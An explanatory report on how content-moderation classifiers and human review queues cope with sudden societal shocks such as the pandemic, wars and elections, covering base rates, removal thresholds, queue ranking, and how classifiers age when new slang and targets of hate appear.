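# How safety classifiers and content moderation fared during sudden societal shocks

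## How a moderation system works and what a sudden shock changes

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and removing or restricting what breaks them. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite Facebook's figures for the spring of 2023, when it had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer. Because of this volume, large platforms use software to check most posts and have people judge a small remainder. Users who disagree with a decision can appeal. Engineers tune this system on past posts, most of which date from ordinary times. A lockdown, a war or an election can change what is posted, who posts it and how many reviewers are at work, sometimes within days.

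### The path of one post

Suppose someone films the aftermath of a street clash and uploads the clip with a one-line caption. The platform's first and simplest check is to compute a digital fingerprint of the clip and look for it in a matching bank, which stores fingerprints of known items, most of which reviewers have already judged. If the clip is an exact or near copy of a judged item, the platform automatically applies the earlier verdict. Matching is the older half of the technology. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* traces it to copyright enforcement as early as 2007 and to child sexual abuse material from 2009.

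Matching works well on viral material and badly on small edits. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three images: a false health headline, a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and a near-identical version in which two changed words make the headline true. A loose match removes the true headline, and a strict match misses the screenshot. Matching also repeats any mistake people make when adding to a bank. The Oversight Board, an independent body that rules on Meta's moderation decisions, describes one such mistake in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024). A reviewer wrongly added a political cartoon to a bank, Meta's systems removed copies of it en masse, and 98% of the 215 users who appealed won.

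The clip of the street clash is new, so the bank holds no match and the clip goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely each item is to break a rule. There may be one classifier for graphic violence and another for hate speech. For years, classifiers learned from thousands of hand-labelled examples. Newer ones are large language models that receive the written rule along with the post. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the input $q$ combines an instruction, the policy and the content, and the model estimates $P(y=1 \mid q)$, the probability that the content violates the policy. The model also writes out its reasoning, but its final output is still a label and a probability.

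At Meta, a separate system uses a post's score to decide whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a person for review. The score above which the system acts is called the threshold. According to Lykouris and Weng, platforms commonly use two thresholds. Posts that score above the upper one are removed, posts that score below the lower one stay up, and people review the rest.

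The thresholds determine which mistakes the platform makes. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rule. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering a removal threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The platform then removes more content that is allowed (over-enforcement) and leaves up less content that breaks the rules (under-enforcement).

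The same errors can look large or small depending on the measure. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about 10% of removals were mistakes, but these mistakes affected less than 0.1% of all posts. The second figure is so small mainly because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

Platforms differ a good deal in how much moderation they leave to people. YouTube lets software decide only when its confidence is high and sends most flagged videos to a trained reviewer first. On X, people had to handle 99.75% of the more than two million hate-speech posts removed, according to the company's 2024 transparency report, cited in *HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023) describes most of the company's removals as automatic. According to the same page, in most categories Meta's technology finds more than 90% of the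 content the company acts on before any user reports it. That figure can include posts that software found and a person then judged, so it doesn't measure how many decisions were automatic.

The clip lands between the thresholds and joins a queue. Meta (2024) orders its queue by severity, how fast a post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) adds that posts needing context go to reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge, who can pass hard cases to in-house specialists. Review capacity is the number of items reviewers can judge in a given time. A post left up while it waits for review keeps collecting views. In Lykouris and Weng's model, a post draws views only for a limited time, so a correct but late decision may prevent very little harm.

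If the reviewer removes the clip, the uploader may also receive a strike, a penalty recorded against the account. Accumulated strikes lead to posting restrictions and eventually a disabled account, so a burst of wrong automatic removals can do more damage than the lost posts alone. The uploader can appeal, and at YouTube a person then reviews the case. Appeals can also give the platform information that the classifier never had. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against hate-speech removals, according to the Oversight Board. Eight in ten of those users chose a new option to explain the context, and one in three of them said the post was a joke. Meta has also worked on using patterns in appeals to trace the causes of false positives, according to its *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*.

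### The two jobs of reviewers

The reviewer's verdict on the clip settles the case and becomes a training label, an example used to train the next version of the classifier. Meta uses every reviewer decision this way. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes human review as necessary for training and as a check on automated systems, with reviewers clearing millions of flagged videos each quarter. The classifier's accuracy therefore depends on reviewers' labels and checks.

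When a platform loses reviewers, it quickly notices the drop in review capacity because the queue grows. It can take much longer to notice the loss of fresh labels, because the classifier keeps producing scores and nothing in them shows that they have become less reliable.

Even when reviewers are available, they label only the content the system sends them, a problem that Lykouris and Weng call selective sampling. If a new kind of abuse scores low, it stays up, no reviewer labels it, and the classifier doesn't learn to score it higher. *PinSieve* (2026), on a content-quality system in production, warns that naive retraining on such feedback can amplify blind spots. The labels also arrive late. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) models a setting where language models screen cases before experts do, and a label becomes available only after a case has waited in the queue and an expert has reviewed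 it. In a surge, a long queue may therefore delay labels for the newest material.

Platforms get around the gap mainly by drawing content at random, regardless of its score, and having it labelled. Reviewers have traditionally done this labelling too. Platforms use the labels to estimate prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content.

By mid-2026 language models had replaced about half of Meta's human review requests, and Meta aimed to have them take over nine in ten tasks for certain content types by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than people and found 10% more violations. Critics inside the company said the rollout was too fast and the performance metrics insufficient. Meta rejects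 this criticism. People still set the policies, evaluate the models and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

The effect on the second job is harder to judge. Meta trained these models partly on past human decisions in appeals, and when a model answers a review request, there is no new human decision to train the next model on. But Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* that moderators cannot produce training data fast enough to keep up with new slang or coded hate speech, while language models can label raw data or invent examples in bulk. These labels have their own biases, though. Research that Kath and colleagues review found that some models consistently labelled too little content as abusive and others too much, depending on how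 their developers had trained them.

### Five things a shock can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it now receives. A shock can cause this shift in several ways, and it can also affect the people who work with the classifier.

A sudden shock may change the mix of content a classifier receives. After an attack, for example, a violence classifier trained mostly on street fights and film scenes starts receiving eyewitness footage and news reports, much of it posted to document or condemn the attack.

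The base rate, the share of all items that break the rule, may also change. No platform publishes it directly, but prevalence gives a hint. Violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by about a third "due to real world events", from 0.15–0.16% of views at the end of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Prevalence leaves out content the platform removed before anyone saw it, so it reflects enforcement as well as posting. A change in the base rate alters precision even when the classifier is as good as before.

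Concept drift occurs when the same words or images come to mean something different, so that the right label changes. "Dinner party" was a harmless phrase until anti-vaccine groups on Facebook began using it as a name for themselves. The Oversight Board lists it among several coded terms. A classifier trained on older posts would not have learned to score the phrase highly.

Abusers change their behaviour too. They may misspell a word to get past a filter, or move to places that are about to get attention. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a high-volume advertising campaign that was already aimed at France and Germany and expanded to Hungary ahead of elections there. Such changes can be hard to separate from concept drift, because a code word that a few people adopt to avoid detection can pass into general use.

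Last, review capacity can fall, or stay level while the workload multiplies. YouTube lost much of its review capacity in 2020 when reviewers stayed at home. It chose to let its automated systems remove more content, which more than doubled removals in a quarter.

These changes tend to happen together because one event causes them. A war fills a platform with footage, some of which breaks the rules, and attracts propagandists. People on all sides coin new names for each other. The extra posts are mostly in a few languages, and because platforms route difficult posts by language, those posts pile up with a few teams while reviewers elsewhere can do little to help. In the pandemic, the virus changed what people talked about and also emptied the review centres. The platform's reaction can add a further change, for instance when stricter filtering leads ordinary users to use misspellings and emoji.

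Removal counts from a crisis are therefore hard to interpret on their own. If removals doubled, abuse may have doubled, the platform may have lowered its threshold for removing posts, or a classifier may have mistaken news for propaganda.

### Scheduled and unscheduled, temporary and lasting

Platforms know when an election will take place, so they can hire, translate and test beforehand. Meta reported separate election responses for Norway, the Czech Republic, Ireland and the Netherlands in the second half of 2025 alone. Abusers can also plan around the date, as the Hungarian example suggests. Pandemics, attacks and wars come with little or no warning, so platforms have to work with the classifiers and language teams they already have.

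A platform can prepare a procedure for responding to a crisis. Meta announced its protocol in August 2022, following a recommendation from the Oversight Board. *Crisis Policy Protocol* (2023) sets out how the company assesses a crisis and chooses temporary measures. For example, Meta can designate a place a Temporary High-Risk Location, which triggers special handling of violent content there. Meta also counts high-risk elections as crises, so the protocol covers them too.

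How long a shock lasts matters as much as how much warning it gives. Meta promises in *How We Adapt Our Systems In Response To Heightened Risk* (2022) to turn off a temporary measure once the signals it tracks return to normal and the risk has subsided. This suits a brief spike much better than a lasting change, because a word may keep its new meaning and a company may never rehire the reviewers it let go. Returning to the old normal is then the wrong goal, and the classifier needs new labels and thresholds. During the first weeks, nobody can be sure whether the change will last.

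### Where the evidence comes from

Company reports are the only source that covers a whole platform. Their main weakness is that the company designs the measurements and can change them. Meta's prevalence figures for several categories rose in the third quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed largely to better reviewer training and workflows that affected how people labelled the samples. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) described an earlier case. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports, which adds a further complication from the second half of 2026. Global averages also hide short failures, and could easily hide a week of bad decisions in one country. The H1 2026 report mentions, in half a sentence, a bug that more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period".

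Oversight Board decisions can provide more detail, because the Board can learn which threshold Meta changed and whether anyone looked at a post before it was removed. But the Board takes only the cases it expects to have the biggest lasting impact, as an article excerpted by The Living Library explains, so its cases are not a random sample. They can prove that a kind of failure occurred, but they are almost no help in estimating how often. The Board wants access to data that would allow checks on accuracy beyond individual cases.

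Outside researchers are independent, but they mostly see the posts that stayed up, without the scores, the thresholds or the removed material. Those who test classifiers on public datasets avoid this problem, but their results are subject to the datasets' flaws. Park and colleagues cite work by Gordon and others that found such a flaw in a popular toxicity benchmark, even without a shock. A model had scored 0.95, where 1 is perfect ranking and 0.5 is guessing, but its score fell to 0.73 once the researchers allowed for annotators who contradicted themselves.

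## What a surge does to error rates and review queues

An event that changes the base rate also changes a classifier's precision, even if its recall and false positive rate stay the same. With $r$ for recall, $f$ for the false positive rate and $b$ for the base rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

The numerator is the share of all posts that the classifier flags correctly, and the denominator adds the share it flags by mistake. When violations are rare, $1-b$ is close to 1, so even a tiny $f$ can produce more mistaken flags than correct ones.

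*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) considers a hypothetical computer system in which 20 of a million daily log records come from break-ins. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would still be false. Axelsson expected that a security officer who kept getting false alarms would start ignoring all alarms.

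Rule-breaking posts are rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues had native speakers label 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average across eight languages, 0.29% were hateful. No threshold on any classifier they tried gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, reached high recall only at very low precision, though newer models may do better.

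### The same classifier on two days

The rest of this section uses an invented example. On a normal day, a platform receives one million posts, and 1% of them break a rule. The classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 8,000 of the 10,000 violating posts and 4,950 of the 990,000 harmless ones. That is 12,950 flags in total, with a precision of 62%. The classifier misses the other 2,000 violating posts.

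Suppose a war then breaks out and the platform receives five million posts in a day, 4% of them violating. The unchanged classifier now produces 184,000 flags, of which 87% are right. Misses rise from 2,000 to 40,000, because there are five times as many posts and violations are four times as common among them. If each miss does the same harm as before, harm grows twentyfold. Wrongful flags also grow almost fivefold, because there are more harmless posts to get wrong. Precision is still higher than before the war, so anyone watching it alone would think the system had improved.

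Assuming that the false positive rate stays at 0.5% is optimistic, though. If many of the new harmless posts are news footage that resembles the violent clips the classifier learned from, and the rate rises to 2%, wrongful flags quadruple to 96,000 and precision falls to 62.5%. That is almost exactly the normal day's precision, because the higher base rate raises precision about as much as the news footage lowers it. But there are about twenty times as many mistakes of each kind as on the normal day.

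Tonneau and colleagues found this kind of confusion in tweets from an ordinary day. Of the 0.5% of tweets that the models scored as most hateful, 38% were merely offensive, meaning profane or aggressive without attacking a protected group. The models also misclassified tweets that quoted or mentioned hate without expressing it. People probably swear more and quote their enemies more in a war, so a crisis could make both mistakes more common.

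Now suppose the platform, alarmed by the 40,000 misses, lowers its threshold. Recall rises to 92% and the false positive rate to 6%.

| Invented example | Flags | Correct flags | Wrongful flags | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 12,950 | 8,000 | 4,950 | 2,000 | 62% |
| Surge, same error rates | 184,000 | 160,000 | 24,000 | 40,000 | 87% |
| Surge with news footage | 256,000 | 160,000 | 96,000 | 40,000 | 62.5% |
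| The same, with a lower threshold | 472,000 | 184,000 | 288,000 | 16,000 | 39% |

The lower threshold catches 24,000 more violating posts and flags 192,000 more harmless ones, or eight wrongful flags for each extra catch.

### When a lower threshold is worth it

Whether eight to one is a bad bargain depends on what the two mistakes cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general rule. Let $p$ be the probability that a post breaks the rule, $C_{FP}$ the cost of acting against a harmless post and $C_{FN}$ the cost of missing a violating one, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$, and leaving the post alone has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

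$$(1-p)\,C_{FP} < p\,C_{FN}$$

and collecting the terms in $p$ gives

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The right threshold for removing a post depends only on how bad a wrongful removal is relative to a missed violation. If a wrongful removal is four times as bad, the platform should remove a post when it is more than 80% likely to violate the rules. If the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

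A crisis makes both misses and wrongful removals more harmful. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, points in *Crisis response protocol* (2026) to earlier crises in which people used online services to incite hatred and violence, which can lead to violence offline. But a wrongly removed post may be a warning about a blocked road or the only footage of an attack, and a strike may silence a witness for the week when people most need to hear from them. Suppose that in ordinary times a wrongful removal does four times as much harm as a miss, so the right threshold for removal is 80%. If both harms quadruple, the threshold stays at 80%. If the harm from a miss quadruples and the harm from a wrongful removal only doubles, it falls to 67%. The threshold should rise if the harm from wrongful removals grows by the larger factor, so a crisis alone doesn't justify lowering it.

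In the hypothetical surge, the lower threshold flags 216,000 more posts, and one in nine of them breaks the rule. If the platform removes everything it flags, lowering the threshold is worthwhile only when missing a violation is more than eight times as bad as wrongly removing a post. That ratio is an average across the additional posts. Those that barely reach the new threshold are less likely to break the rule than the rest, so a smaller reduction could be worthwhile even if the full one isn't. Meta made a similar tradeoff when it lowered some of its removal thresholds during the Israel–Gaza war.

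A single threshold also treats every violating post as equally harmful to miss. Elkan uses the example of credit card fraud, where approving a fraudulent payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so it can make sense to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a platform may be justified in acting on a post with a large audience at a lower probability of violation than it would require for a post that ten people will see. Wrongly demoting a post also does less damage than wrongly deleting it, so a platform can reasonably demote a post at a probability too low to justify deletion.

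All this assumes that the classifier's score is an accurate probability. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, point out that some classifiers can't supply one. They also note that base rates and costs are interchangeable in this rule, so doubling the share of violating examples has the same effect as doubling the cost of a miss. If the base rate quadruples and the platform is still using scores from before the surge, it therefore has reason to act on lower scores, even if neither cost has changed. Elkan derived a formula for correcting the scores, but it assumes that violating posts and harmless posts each look the way they did before, which is no longer true once the news footage arrives.

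A classifier may still rank posts well even if its scores are poor estimates of probability. In the Twitter data, about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Since only 0.29% of all tweets were hateful, roughly one in 22 of these high-scoring tweets was hateful. That rate is too low to justify deleting posts automatically, but a reviewer who starts with the highest scores finds far more hate than one who reads at random.

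### Fifteen thousand reviews a day

Suppose the platform sends every flagged post to reviewers, who can judge 15,000 a day. On the normal day they receive 12,950, so utilisation, the share of capacity in use, is 86%, and they could judge 2,050 more.

When reviewers are already working near capacity, a small increase in work can cause long delays. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review queues before making them. In one test, moving a queue to a different review site raised utilisation there from 96.4% to 99.6%. This was only about 3% more work, but the average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343. In the simplest textbook queue, the average wait is proportional to $\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $\rho$ is utilisation, so it rises steeply as $\rho$ approaches 1. Posts arrive irregularly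 and review times vary, so a team with no slack can't catch up after a busy hour.

When the load exceeds 100% of reviewers' capacity, the average wait keeps growing. In the invented surge, leaving aside the news footage, 184,000 flagged posts arrive each day and reviewers judge 15,000 of them, or 8%, so the backlog grows by 169,000 a day. If the surge lasts a week and then ends, nearly 1.2 million posts are waiting. At the normal spare capacity of 2,050 posts a day, clearing them would take about 19 months, so most will go unreviewed even if the platform never decides to skip them.

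Lowering the threshold makes this worse if reviewers take flagged posts in order of arrival, and so see a fair sample of the flags. In the surge with news footage, they find about 9,400 violating posts a day. After the platform lowers its threshold, they find about 5,850, because more of their 15,000 reviews go to harmless posts. The platform then removes fewer violating posts even though the classifier flags more of them. This loss disappears if reviewers start with the highest-scoring posts, since the extra posts are then at the bottom of the queue.

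Lykouris and Weng argue against using a fixed threshold to decide which posts enter the review queue. A threshold set for quiet hours sends reviewers too many posts in busy ones, and one set for busy hours leaves them underused when it is quiet. Under their rule, a post goes to review only if the expected loss from leaving the decision to software outweighs the delay that reviewing it would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts already waiting, so the expected loss needed to justify a review rises as the queue grows.

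They also question the habit of sending reviewers the posts that score near the middle. Human review adds little when posts of one type are all mildly objectionable, but it adds a lot when a type uses the same words for jokes and real threats, even if the average post of that type looks clearly harmless. Their proofs cover arrivals and capacity that vary over time, but the evidence that the rule works comes from theory and simulations.

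### Which posts reviewers see first

When reviewers can judge only 8% of the queue, the order of review largely determines which posts they judge at all. For example, the queue might include these three posts. The first is an insult that someone reported yesterday and hardly anyone will see again. The second is a credible threat against a family, posted in a group of 200 people. The third is a graphic clip that half a million people will probably have watched by evening.

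If reviewers take posts in order of arrival, they review the insult first. In the hypothetical surge, a post that arrives at the end of the first day waits 11 days for review, and one that arrives on the fifth day waits more than 46. According to *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025), which uses takedown data from five platforms, removing illegal content within a day significantly reduces how many people see it, while removal after more than 46 days is futile. Reviewers would therefore spend the crisis on posts that people have stopped looking at, while new posts stayed up unreviewed.

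Something similar may have happened on Facebook after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) reports a sharp rise in late removals from January 12, the day after Facebook announced a policy change. The timing suggests that Facebook was applying the new policy to older posts. If so, the policy changed too late to stop those posts from reaching nearly all of their potential audience. A long review queue has the same effect.

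Facebook had by then moved its review queue from chronological order to the three-factor ranking that Meta still used in 2024. In *How We Review Content*, King and Gotimer (2020) acknowledge that reviewers would be less likely to look at reports of low-severity content that few people were seeing.

Ranking by severity alone puts the threat first and is easy to defend, but in a long surge reviewers may never reach the less severe categories. Makhijani and colleagues warn that a queue can go unreviewed if everyone qualified to work on it is also qualified to work on a more important one. They simulated 51 queues in three groups, comparing a strict ranking of the groups with a scheme that reserved 40% of assignments for the middle group. Strict ranking prevented more harm for the effort when reviewers were scarce, and the mixed scheme did so when they were plentiful. A surge makes reviewers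 scarce, so it favours the ranking that can leave lower categories unreviewed and without fresh labels. Makhijani and colleagues also tested adding points for time spent waiting, which eventually brings an old post to the top but makes urgent posts wait longer. Any ranking by severity relies on estimates, because a post's actual severity isn't known until someone reviews it.

Ranking by reach puts the clip first. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of this ranking that platforms use. One multiplies the probability of a violation by the post's current views, the other by its predicted future views. (Some platforms ignore views and rank by probability alone.) A small example in the paper shows that both versions perform poorly on posts that might go viral.

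In each period one text post and one video arrive, and reviewers have time to check one item. An unreviewed text does 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in all. An unreviewed video does 3 units in its first period, then has an even chance of doing either no more harm or 6 units in each of the next four periods, so its expected total is 15. The video ranks first on both current harm (3 against 2) and expected total harm (15 against 10), so reviewers following either rule take every new video and never reach a text. The average harm is then 10 units per period. If reviewers instead wait one period to see whether each video goes viral, then review that video if it has and the new text if it hasn't, the average falls to 8.

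Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a ranking that a platform could use, mainly by capping predicted views so that posts with a slim chance of an enormous audience can't dominate the queue. They simulated platforms that could review 1% to 20% of the queue, using real view counts from YouTube videos and made-up violation probabilities. Their method cut views of violating posts by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules, and it matched those rules' results with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. These savings are useful but small compared with a surge that multiplies the queue by 14.

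Ranking posts by reach first leaves the threat in the small group unreviewed, perhaps permanently. It would do the same to abuse in a language with few speakers, where even the most popular post has a modest audience. In its *Draft illegal content codes of practice for user to user services*, Ofcom asks larger or riskier platforms to consider reach, severity and likelihood together, but doesn't fix the weights. The weights considerably affect what gets reviewed. Makhijani and colleagues simulated a boost for posts about civic matters, health and Covid-19, and found that reviewers covered more of those topics but less of the widely viewed content overall. A modest boost achieved at least half of the possible gain while only slightly reducing other coverage.

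Even with a sensible ranking, a review queue needs enough moderators. Tonneau and colleagues simulated reviewers who worked through tweets in order of predicted hatefulness and early engagement. With the staff numbers Twitter had reported, they would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, on average across six languages. German did well with about 1,000 moderators, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated at reported staffing. The simulation covers only text from a single ordinary day. It deliberately assumes slow, thorough reviews, so the true figure could be higher. Twitter's actual moderation looks worse than the simulation. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still up, and the company had been no more likely to remove violent or popular ones than the rest.

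Ofcom's draft codes also ask platforms to plan their staffing with sudden external events in mind. Facebook's simulator can model such a surge, for example around an election, by resampling past review jobs until there are enough. But resampling roughly preserves the mix of jobs and the time they take. The simulator can therefore show what happens when there is more of the same work, as in the first version of the invented surge, but it would not predict the effect of the news footage.

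## Classifiers facing words and targets they were not trained on

In the hypothetical surge, the classifier kept catching at least 80% of rule-breaking posts. In a real event, that share can fall below 80% within days, because people start attacking groups that barely existed a month earlier, using words that no reviewer has labelled.

### How an event changes the language of abuse

Before 2020 hardly anyone had a reason to insult "antimaskers". The pandemic created that target and new insults, such as "maskhole" for someone who refuses to wear a mask. "BoomerRemover" was a joke name for the virus, which hit older people hardest. People also made insults from familiar words, joining "China" and "virus", which were harmless in most posts, into "chinavirus".

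A classifier trained on labelled posts learns which words and word combinations tend to appear in posts that break the rule. It may still catch a new kind of hate if the post contains a familiar obscenity. *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2022) tested this by training classifiers on two large collections of pre-pandemic posts and running them on two collections of pandemic tweets, mostly about anti-Asian hate. In one tweet collection, 85% of the abusive tweets contained profanity or plain insults. In the other, only about 8% did, and a reader had to know about the pandemic to recognise the rest as abusive.

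The usual score in this research is F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

F1 combines precision and recall into a score from 0 to 1 that stays close to the lower of the two. A classifier with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1 gets 0.18, although their average is 0.5. The pre-pandemic classifiers scored 0.65 and 0.69 on the openly abusive collection but 0.29 and 0.27 on the subtler one. They did not flag a tweet that called the "chinavirus" a biological attack by China.

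These scores exaggerate the difference, because F1 depends on the base rate. Flagging every post gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $b$, so $F_1 = 2b/(1+b)$. The openly abusive collection was 43% abusive, so flagging everything would have scored 0.60. The subtler one was 19% abusive, so the same approach would have scored 0.32, more than the old classifiers did. On a measure of ranking that doesn't depend on the base rate, where guessing scores 0.5, the old classifiers scored 0.73 and 0.74 on open abuse and 0.69 and 0.64 on the subtle kind. They were mediocre at both and somewhat worse at the subtle kind.

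Training on even a small set of pandemic tweets helped a lot. A classifier trained on 2,319 tweets from the openly abusive collection scored 0.62 on the subtler one. Training on 16,000 tweets from the subtler collection itself raised the score to 0.74. Some of the gain may come from annotators using more similar definitions of abuse, since the older collections labelled general toxicity rather than hostility to East Asians.

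Old words with new meanings can also lead platforms to remove harmless posts. *HALTT* (Franzese, Benamara and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 English words that have both a hateful and a harmless sense, including "snowflake", "ratchet" and "karen". Banning these words outright would also remove weather reports that mention snowflakes and advertisements for ratchets.

### Three waves of hate on Twitter

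*Moderating New Waves of Online Hate with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Vishwamitra, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest study of hate after sudden events. It introduced a detection system, HateGuard, and also measured how existing tools performed. The researchers used hashtags to collect 507 million tweets about Covid-19, the attack on the US Capitol and the Russian invasion of Ukraine, posted between December 2019 and December 2022. After they removed retweets, non-English tweets and tweets with no real text, 31,549 remained. Crowd workers labelled 4,000 of these and two of the researchers checked the labels. In the end, 1,647 tweets (41%) were labelled hateful.

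The researchers divide hashtag use in every category into the same three phases of buildup, peak and decline. Anti-Asian hashtags built up as the US began screening travellers from China, peaked in February and March 2020, and faded slowly. Hashtags mocking older people peaked in March and April. Hashtags related to the Capitol attack peaked in January 2021, the month of the attack, while those related to Ukraine peaked in September 2022, seven months after the invasion. Vishwamitra and colleagues hope to detect a wave during its buildup, from a handful of early posts.

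That would be harder than the curves suggest. An algorithm found the turning points, but two of the researchers matched them to news events when they already knew which hashtags had caught on. The curves also count hashtags, not hateful posts. In the labelled sample, anti-Asian hate was most frequent in the third quarter of 2020, months after the hashtags had peaked. A fall in hashtag use could mean that moderation worked, people lost interest or they switched to other words.

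The researchers then ran four commercial moderation tools on the labelled tweets. The last column below was calculated for this report from the precision and recall, assuming that each tool processed all 4,000 tweets.

| Tool | Precision | Recall | F1 | Harmless tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai Text Moderation | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 23% |
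| Azure Text Moderation (Microsoft) | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 13% |
| IBM Toxic Comment Classifier | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 5% |

Perspective had the highest F1 of the tools tested, but it flagged only 31% of the hateful tweets and about 23% of the harmless ones, which is not far from flagging at random. Flagging every tweet would have given a higher F1, 0.58.

### Why the tools did so badly

These numbers don't isolate the effect of new language, because the study has no score for the same tools on ordinary hate in the same setup. The tools might have done poorly on any tweets collected this way. The hashtags were chosen to concentrate hate, which makes up 41% of this sample, compared with 0.29% of the random tweets that Tonneau and colleagues had labelled. Even the harmless tweets come from heated arguments, which make mistaken flags more likely. All the tweets are in English, so the study doesn't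 cover languages where detection was already weak, as it was for Hebrew at Meta.

The researchers' definition of hate matters at least as much. Their annotators counted political groups, anti-maskers and anti-vaxxers as identities, and they also counted attacks on named individuals as hate. Most of the Capitol hashtags ridicule Donald Trump or his supporters (#MAGAMorons, for instance). A tool built to detect attacks on race or religion could interpret such a tweet correctly and still not flag it, because its rule doesn't cover the group being attacked.

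Classifiers can do much worse when only the target of an attack changes. *Classification is a RAG problem* (Willats, Pennington et al., 2025) tested this with HateCheck, a set of short, invented sentences about seven familiar groups, including Muslims, women and immigrants. Perspective's score for attacks on identity had an F1 of 0.85 on these sentences. It fell to 0.14 when the same kinds of sentence were about Trump voters, homeless people and furries, a subculture of people who identify with animal characters. Llama Guard 3, Meta's open safety classifier, fell from 0.89 to 0.42 when restricted to its hate category. The sentences contained no new slang, so unfamiliar words can't explain the drop.

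The recall of 0.15 to 0.31 therefore reflects both tweets the tools misinterpreted and tweets their rules didn't cover. A platform needs to distinguish the two because new labels or a better model can fix the misinterpretations, but people have to decide whether anti-maskers should get the same protection as a religious group.

### How quickly classifiers age

Classifiers also get worse in quieter times. Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, measured this by splitting the same datasets in two ways. They trained and tested classifiers on posts drawn at random from the whole period, then trained on the oldest 70% of posts and tested on the newest 15%, as a platform has to do. They scored the classifiers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for abusive and harmless posts, given here out of 100.

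Changes in topic seem to hurt a classifier more than the passage of time does. On English tweets spanning 33 months, a standard classifier's score fell from 83 to 66 when it was tested on tweets newer than its training data. The drop was almost ten points on Italian tweets about immigrants, Roma and Muslims spanning 26 months, and half a point on a dataset spanning only ten days. But it was less than one point on Chinese posts spanning eight years, perhaps because they were all about sexism.

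Jin and colleagues extended Italian work from 2020 by Florio and others, who found that training data from close to the test period improved results greatly, while adding more data did not.

During an upheaval, this ageing can happen within weeks. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) used social media comments from the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh. Models trained on comments from July 5 to August 5 scored 19 to 28 points lower in macro F1 on comments from the rest of August than on comments from the earlier period. By then the government had fallen, and people were talking about new actors and new worries. The models were classifying sentiment, so the figures may not apply to hate speech detection. But they suggest that a platform that retrains its classifier in the first month of a crisis may need to retrain it again in the second.

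A team updating a classifier should keep the older training data, because old forms of hate persist after new ones appear. In *ParsHate* (2026), which covers Persian hate speech from 2013 to 2022, models trained on recent posts performed poorly on posts from earlier years, and training on all the years together gave steadier results.

### Retraining or rewriting the prompt

The traditional way to update a classifier is to retrain it. A platform collects examples of the new abuse, writes guidelines, trains annotators, has them label the examples, then trains and tests the new version. Vishwamitra and colleagues say this takes months. According to Perspective's documentation, which they cite, retraining needs at least 20,000 examples of a label.

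HateGuard changes the instructions given to GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, without changing the model itself. Human moderators first pick out a few posts from the start of a wave (10 to 20 in the experiments). A program extracts the most characteristic words from these posts and checks a dictionary database to see which are new. HateGuard then adds the new targets and insults to a fixed series of questions that GPT-4 answers for every post.

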